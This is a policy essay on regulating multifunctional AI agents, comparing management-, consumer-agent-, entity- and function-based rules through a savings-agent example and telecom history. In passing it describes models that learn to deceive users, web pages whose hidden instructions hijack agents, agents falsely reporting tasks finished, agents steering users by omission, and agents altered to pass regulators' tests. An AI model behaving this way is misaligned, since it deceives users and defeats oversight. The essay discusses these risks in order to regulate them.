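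Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, begin with the problem that one system has too many functions for most lists to cover. Regulators normally choose among a few instruments. They can prescribe a precaution, such as a confirmation screen before every purchase, but no single set of precautions suits a system that also drafts letters and discusses symptoms. They can set a standard for results, such as a maximum error rate, but they would have to measure results for each function. Or they can leave injured people to sue, which works badly when nobody can easily trace the harm or prove its cause.

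Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation. It requires a company to study the risks of its own system, write a plan to control them, carry out the plan and keep revising it. Regulators or outside auditors check the plan and whether the company follows it. American seafood processors are already regulated this way. A rule written for canned tuna would be little use to a company that smokes salmon, so each processor has to identify where its own products could become contaminated and control those points.

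A developer under such a regime would have to recognize that its agent can move money, work out what could go wrong, set spending limits and test them. The regulator wouldn't first need to decide whether the product was a broker. This approach is only partly function-based. The company has a duty to plan whatever its agent does, but the contents of the plan depend on the agent's functions.

One risk is that companies will write impressive plans and change nothing. In a 2007 study of American state laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, Lori Bennear found that releases fell more in states with such laws, though the benefit seemed to fade after about six years. Coglianese and Crum accept that the approach depends on capable regulators with enough money and expert staff. This condition matters because an auditor who can't tell a good test of an agent from a poor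 one will probably just check the paperwork.

### Help for consumers, then loyalty

*Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) traces the problem to a nearly century-old gap in American law. During the Great Depression, Congress strengthened unions, which help workers, and regulated the brokers and advisers who help investors. Its consumer legislation covered buyers and sellers but not third parties who might help buyers. Van Loo uses "consumer agent" for any private third party, human or software, that works for a consumer in dealings with another business.

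Under the proposal, lawmakers would first make sure consumers can get such help, if necessary by forcing businesses to give the helper access to data. They would then make sure the helper is loyal, by imposing a fiduciary duty in some cases and banning certain payments in others.

The steps are connected, because a helper without access is more likely to become disloyal. When shops keep blocking an agent, its developer has to pay for data or find ways round the blocks. If subscriptions don't cover those costs, the developer has more reason to take money from sellers. Losing access can also force a helper to close. Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet, shut down after Twitter ended its free access.

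Mortgage brokers show why loyalty needs its own rule. Before the 2007 crisis, brokers earned more when they steered borrowers towards loans with higher interest rates, and borrowers trusted them because they seemed to be on the borrower's side. Many states and courts have since required brokers to put borrowers first. In a survey from 1979 and 1980, 72% of home buyers made a similar mistake, believing that the seller's cooperating broker represented them.

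Requiring the helper to disclose its commission is a weaker remedy than banning kickbacks. Van Loo cites research in which disclosure sometimes increased trust, because people took it as a sign of honesty and didn't know the law required it. A ban doesn't depend on the consumer noticing anything. It would bar the developer of the savings agent from accepting money from the fund the agent recommended.

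Enforcement would be scattered, at least at first. Van Loo finds the beginnings of the framework in state statutes, court decisions and sector regulators, and wants to extend it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator. The half of the framework that deals with access has proved politically fragile. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed a rule that required banks to share customers' data with services the customers chose. The bureau began reconsidering the rule in 2025, and a federal court barred it from enforcing the rule while it did so.

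Van Loo deliberately doesn't define exactly what counts as a "consumer agent". That is sensible in an article about a change of direction, but a statute would have to specify who owes the duty of loyalty. Amazon sells its own products and also recommends other companies' products, so its shopping assistant might be acting as a helper in one search result and a seller in the next. The order in which legislators grant access and impose a duty of loyalty also matters more than Van Loo's account suggests. If they granted access now and argued about loyalty for ten years, developers would have a right to enter people's accounts during that time without owing those people a matching duty.

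### Regulating the company

Entity-based regulation targets companies, regardless of what their AI systems are called or what those systems do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose placing duties on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. As an illustrative threshold, they suggest covering companies that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one.

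They think both of the usual alternatives regulate the wrong thing. A threshold for models, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, soon stops reflecting what models can do. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. Some dangers come from outside the model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

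Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about uses have a different weakness, because they would cover far more people than the developers who understand the technology. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job. Since a social network's algorithm influences who sees a vacancy, a business might have needed both documents just to advertise one online. They add that users can't be expected to detect that a model learned during training to deceive people, especially when it is deceiving them.

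The Texas example is a fair criticism of a very wide trigger but a weaker criticism of a narrow one. A trigger such as "could materially affect access to a job" covers almost anything that happens before an interview, whereas "sends a payment" or "ranks named applicants" covers a specific act.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one by one. But a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight. A widely used agent is more like the account, because its safety depends on what the developer does every day. Fernando Restoy, then head of the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, made a related point in 2021 about the limits of "same activity, same risk, same regulation". He argued that rules for each activity can't replace rules for the institution when the danger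 comes from combining activities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from regular public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, but they don't choose among them or name an enforcer. An article in Lawfare describes one possible enforcer that the US executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. FINRA regulates American brokers in much the same way.

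According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an advocacy group, three states already have statutes on safety frameworks for frontier AI. California's statute combines the two kinds of trigger. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already let authorities treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier. If dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers, they think entity-based rules would still be necessary, but they admit that they have no very good answer for developers below the threshold.

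### The £20,000 under three kinds of rule

The table applies each approach in its pure form to the six steps of the savings example. It assumes that a product-based law has labelled the agent a search service, that a function-based law sets a duty for each act, and that the developer is large enough to be covered by an entity-based law. No country has exactly these rules, and the entity column shows duties that such a law might contain. In every column, the bank and the fund platform keep the duties they have today.

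| Step | Product-based | Function-based | Entity-based | Missed or duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | Developer assesses and reduces the risk of illegal content | Developer does the same and protects personal data in the query | Developer tests for web pages whose hidden instructions hijack its agents | Developer may write three overlapping risk assessments |
| Compares products | Nothing beyond the search duty | Developer explains the ranking and says who paid for a place | No specific duty | Product and entity rules miss paid rankings |
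| Recommends a fund for this user | Nothing beyond the search duty | Developer checks that the fund suits her and takes no secret commission | Developer reports any tendency to deceive users that it finds in a model | Product and entity rules miss ordinary bad advice |
| Opens an account | No duty | Developer obtains her consent; platform checks her identity | No specific duty | Developer and platform may ask for the same documents |
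| Moves the money | No duty | Developer shows her the amount and payee; bank confirms her approval | Developer secures the systems that control its agents | She may approve one payment twice; no rule refunds an approved payment into a poor fund |
| Drafts a claim against the old bank | No duty | Developer checks the facts and legal grounds and keeps her papers confidential | No specific duty | Product and entity rules miss a hopeless claim |

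The function-based column protects this user best, but legislators have to write every duty in it. If they forget claim letters, that cell will be empty, like the one beside it. A duty of loyalty would fill some of the gaps because it would apply to all six steps, including any that legislators hadn't thought of.

The entity-based column has little in it because its rules address a different problem. They won't help anyone see that a fund was unsuitable for money the user needs next spring. But they may be the only rules that apply to a developer whose model learned in training to mislead people, since neither the user nor the bank could detect that from one conversation. The entity-based rules don't apply if the developer is small, while the function-based rules stay the same. If the user runs an open-weight model on her own computer, a regulator may be able to reach only the bank and the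 platform, even with the rules in all three columns.

### Sixty years of functional lines in telecoms

Function-based rules have a long and discouraging history in American telecoms. Telephone companies were common carriers, which had to carry everyone's messages on fair terms at regulated prices. Computing was a competitive business that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) didn't want to regulate. In 1966, when computers had begun to exchange data over telephone lines, the FCC opened the first of its Computer Inquiries to separate carrying messages from processing data.

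The FCC's 1971 decision classified a mixed service by which part was incidental. A service that mainly switched messages and did a little computing counted as communication, and one that mainly computed and did a little message switching counted as data processing. Within a few years, terminals on customers' desks could store and edit text before sending it, and AT&T and IBM were in a legal fight over whether one of AT&T's terminals belonged under communication or data processing.

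In 1980 the FCC tried a clearer distinction. A "basic" service moved the customer's information without altering it, and anything more was "enhanced". Only basic services had common-carrier duties. Telephone companies that sold enhanced services also had to offer the underlying lines to rivals on equal terms, which helped early internet providers reach their customers. These rules worked well in practice for years, though they needed exceptions. For example, speed dialling uses stored information, but the FCC treated it as part of ordinary telephone service.

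Congress wrote a similar division into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines two kinds of service almost entirely by function. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, "regardless of the facilities used". An "information service" offers a capability for storing, processing or retrieving information. Only telecommunications services have common-carrier duties.

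Broadband both carries data unchanged and has come with features such as email and the system that turns a website's name into a numerical address. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as a single information service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision 6–3 in *NCTA v. Brand X* (2005). The majority found the word "offering" ambiguous and deferred to the agency. Justice Scalia objected that a pizzeria that bakes a pizza and brings it to your house can't deny that it offers delivery.

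The classification then changed with the party in the White House. The FCC called broadband a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service in 2017 and a telecommunications service again in 2024. An appeals court upheld the 2015 decision and later most of the 2017 one. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes, and in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself. It held that broadband is an information service because providers give users the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. The ruling left the FCC without the power it had relied on to stop providers from blocking or slowing websites.

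Broadband's legal status changed far more in that decade than what it did for its users. The dispute was mostly about whether a company offers one integrated service or several services together, and the answer determined whether a whole body of regulation applied. An agent's developer could similarly argue that it offers a single assistant, in which financial advice is an ingredient like the pizzeria's delivery.

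The FCC had more success when it imposed a narrower duty. By 2005 people were replacing their telephones with internet calling services, some of which couldn't connect emergency calls properly. The FCC required services that could both call and receive calls from ordinary telephones to provide emergency calling within 120 days, without deciding whether they were telecommunications or information services. A court upheld the order the next year.

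Until the FCC extended the duty in 2019, even that rule did not cover services that allowed only outgoing calls. But the gap affected only one safeguard, and the FCC could close it without reopening the whole classification. Legislators could take the same approach to agents by tying each duty to the danger it addresses, so that less depends on where any one legal boundary falls.

### Seeing the act in time

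A regulator can't monitor millions of private conversations to see when an agent gives advice. The developer can try, but its detector will make mistakes. Suppose one conversation in 200 contains a personal investment recommendation, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 4,750 recommendations, miss 250 and raise 19,900 false alarms, so about four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

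On those invented figures, function-based rules still have some use, but there are limits to what a developer should do automatically. An unnecessary line saying "this may be advice, and we receive no commission" takes the user a second to read, while blocking the answer would deny nearly 20,000 people help that the law allows.

An agent's actions on outside systems are much easier to catch than what it says, because a payment has to pass through software that can stop it. Regulators can also check an agent's permissions before it acts. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data-protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that an agent shouldn't combine three abilities without human oversight: reading untrusted material, accessing sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. The savings agent combines all three, since it reads strangers' websites, sees the user's balance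 and moves her money. An inspector could establish this without reading any conversations.

Investigators can reconstruct other acts afterwards from logs. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, so a log should record what happened in the bank's system as well as what the agent reported. Testing every sequence of actions beforehand is impractical, because an agent with ten tools and five steps has up to 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, possible sequences. A complete log of someone's dealings with her agent endangers her privacy, so developers will have to keep only enough for an investigation.

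### Duties that pile up, and small developers

When each thing an agent does is governed by its own rule, one mistake can break several rules. If an agent used by a bank exposed customers' data, cybersecurity law could require a warning within 24 hours, data-protection law a notice within 72 hours, and financial law another report on its own timetable. Nannini and colleagues list these as separate forms for separate authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports. That would reduce paperwork, but it wouldn't resolve conflicts between duties, such as keeping detailed logs and keeping little personal data.

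Function-based duties can accumulate, but each applies only when the agent performs the relevant function. A request for a recipe triggers none of the financial rules, whereas the AI Act's high-risk label seems to apply to an agent in every task. How much the duties accumulate also depends on how broadly the rules are drafted. A rule covering the final ranking of applicants adds one duty to a hiring process, while a rule covering anything that might influence the process adds dozens.

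Small developers have a stronger complaint, because a company of six people can't employ specialists in payments, medicine and employment law as OpenAI can. Ball and Ramakrishnan count protecting start-ups among the main advantages of a high spending threshold. But exempting small companies is harder to defend when the rules cover individual acts, because a small company's agent can lose £20,000 as easily as a large one's.

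A small developer can avoid some duties by leaving out the payment tool, or by passing the user to a licensed firm that handles the transfer and bears the duties that go with it. Legislators could help by exempting small companies from annual audits and reports while keeping basic protections, such as approval of a payment. The result may still favour large developers, who can offer the whole service themselves, so this objection to function-based rules remains the least fully answered.

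### Which regulator is in charge

Britain has already faced this problem because it chose years ago to regulate the use of AI through existing authorities. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government's 2021 strategy listed the drawbacks, including contradictory approaches in different sectors and overlapping mandates. In the running example, Ofcom would deal with the search, the Financial Conduct Authority with the advice and the payment, the Information Commissioner's Office with the personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority with any misleading claims. These four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. The forum helps them share practice and avoid duplication, but it can't give a user a single decision on a case that involves all four.

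Dividing powers among regulators can also leave some conduct that no regulator can act against. American law bars the FTC from acting against common carriers. When the FTC sued AT&T in 2014 for slowing the connections of customers with "unlimited" data plans, AT&T replied that it was a common carrier because it sold telephone service. In 2016 three Ninth Circuit judges agreed, which implied that any company could put all its business beyond the FTC's reach by running a telephone service on the side. A larger panel of the same court reversed that decision in 2018. It closed the gap by holding that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier activities rather than the whole company.

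The same solution could work for agents. Specialist regulators would handle the acts they know, and a general consumer authority would cover the rest, including the steps between regulated acts. Even with function-based rules, there is a case for a body that oversees the developers themselves. Ritchie and colleagues propose a new British regulator for the most advanced AI development, alongside existing regulators.

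### Influence without a regulated act

An agent can change what a user does without recommending anything. It might list six funds and describe one more warmly, leave out the cheapest, or mention a risk only for the funds that don't pay its developer. Rules tied to specific acts, such as giving advice, tend to miss this kind of influence, because each sentence could be true and none need amount to advice.

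The best argument for adding a duty of loyalty to the rules on individual acts is that it covers what an agent leaves out as well as what it says. But a breach is hard to prove, because a single user will rarely discover that an agent left a fund off the list it gave her, and the developer can usually find an innocent reason for any one answer.

Regulators could instead look for a pattern by sending an agent thousands of similar requests, much as mystery shoppers test banks. They could then compare how often it favours funds that pay the developer with how often it favours equally good funds that don't. A large and consistent difference would be hard to explain innocently. Testing software this way is much cheaper than sending people into branches, but the regulator would have to prevent the developer from recognising the test and changing the agent's behaviour to pass it.
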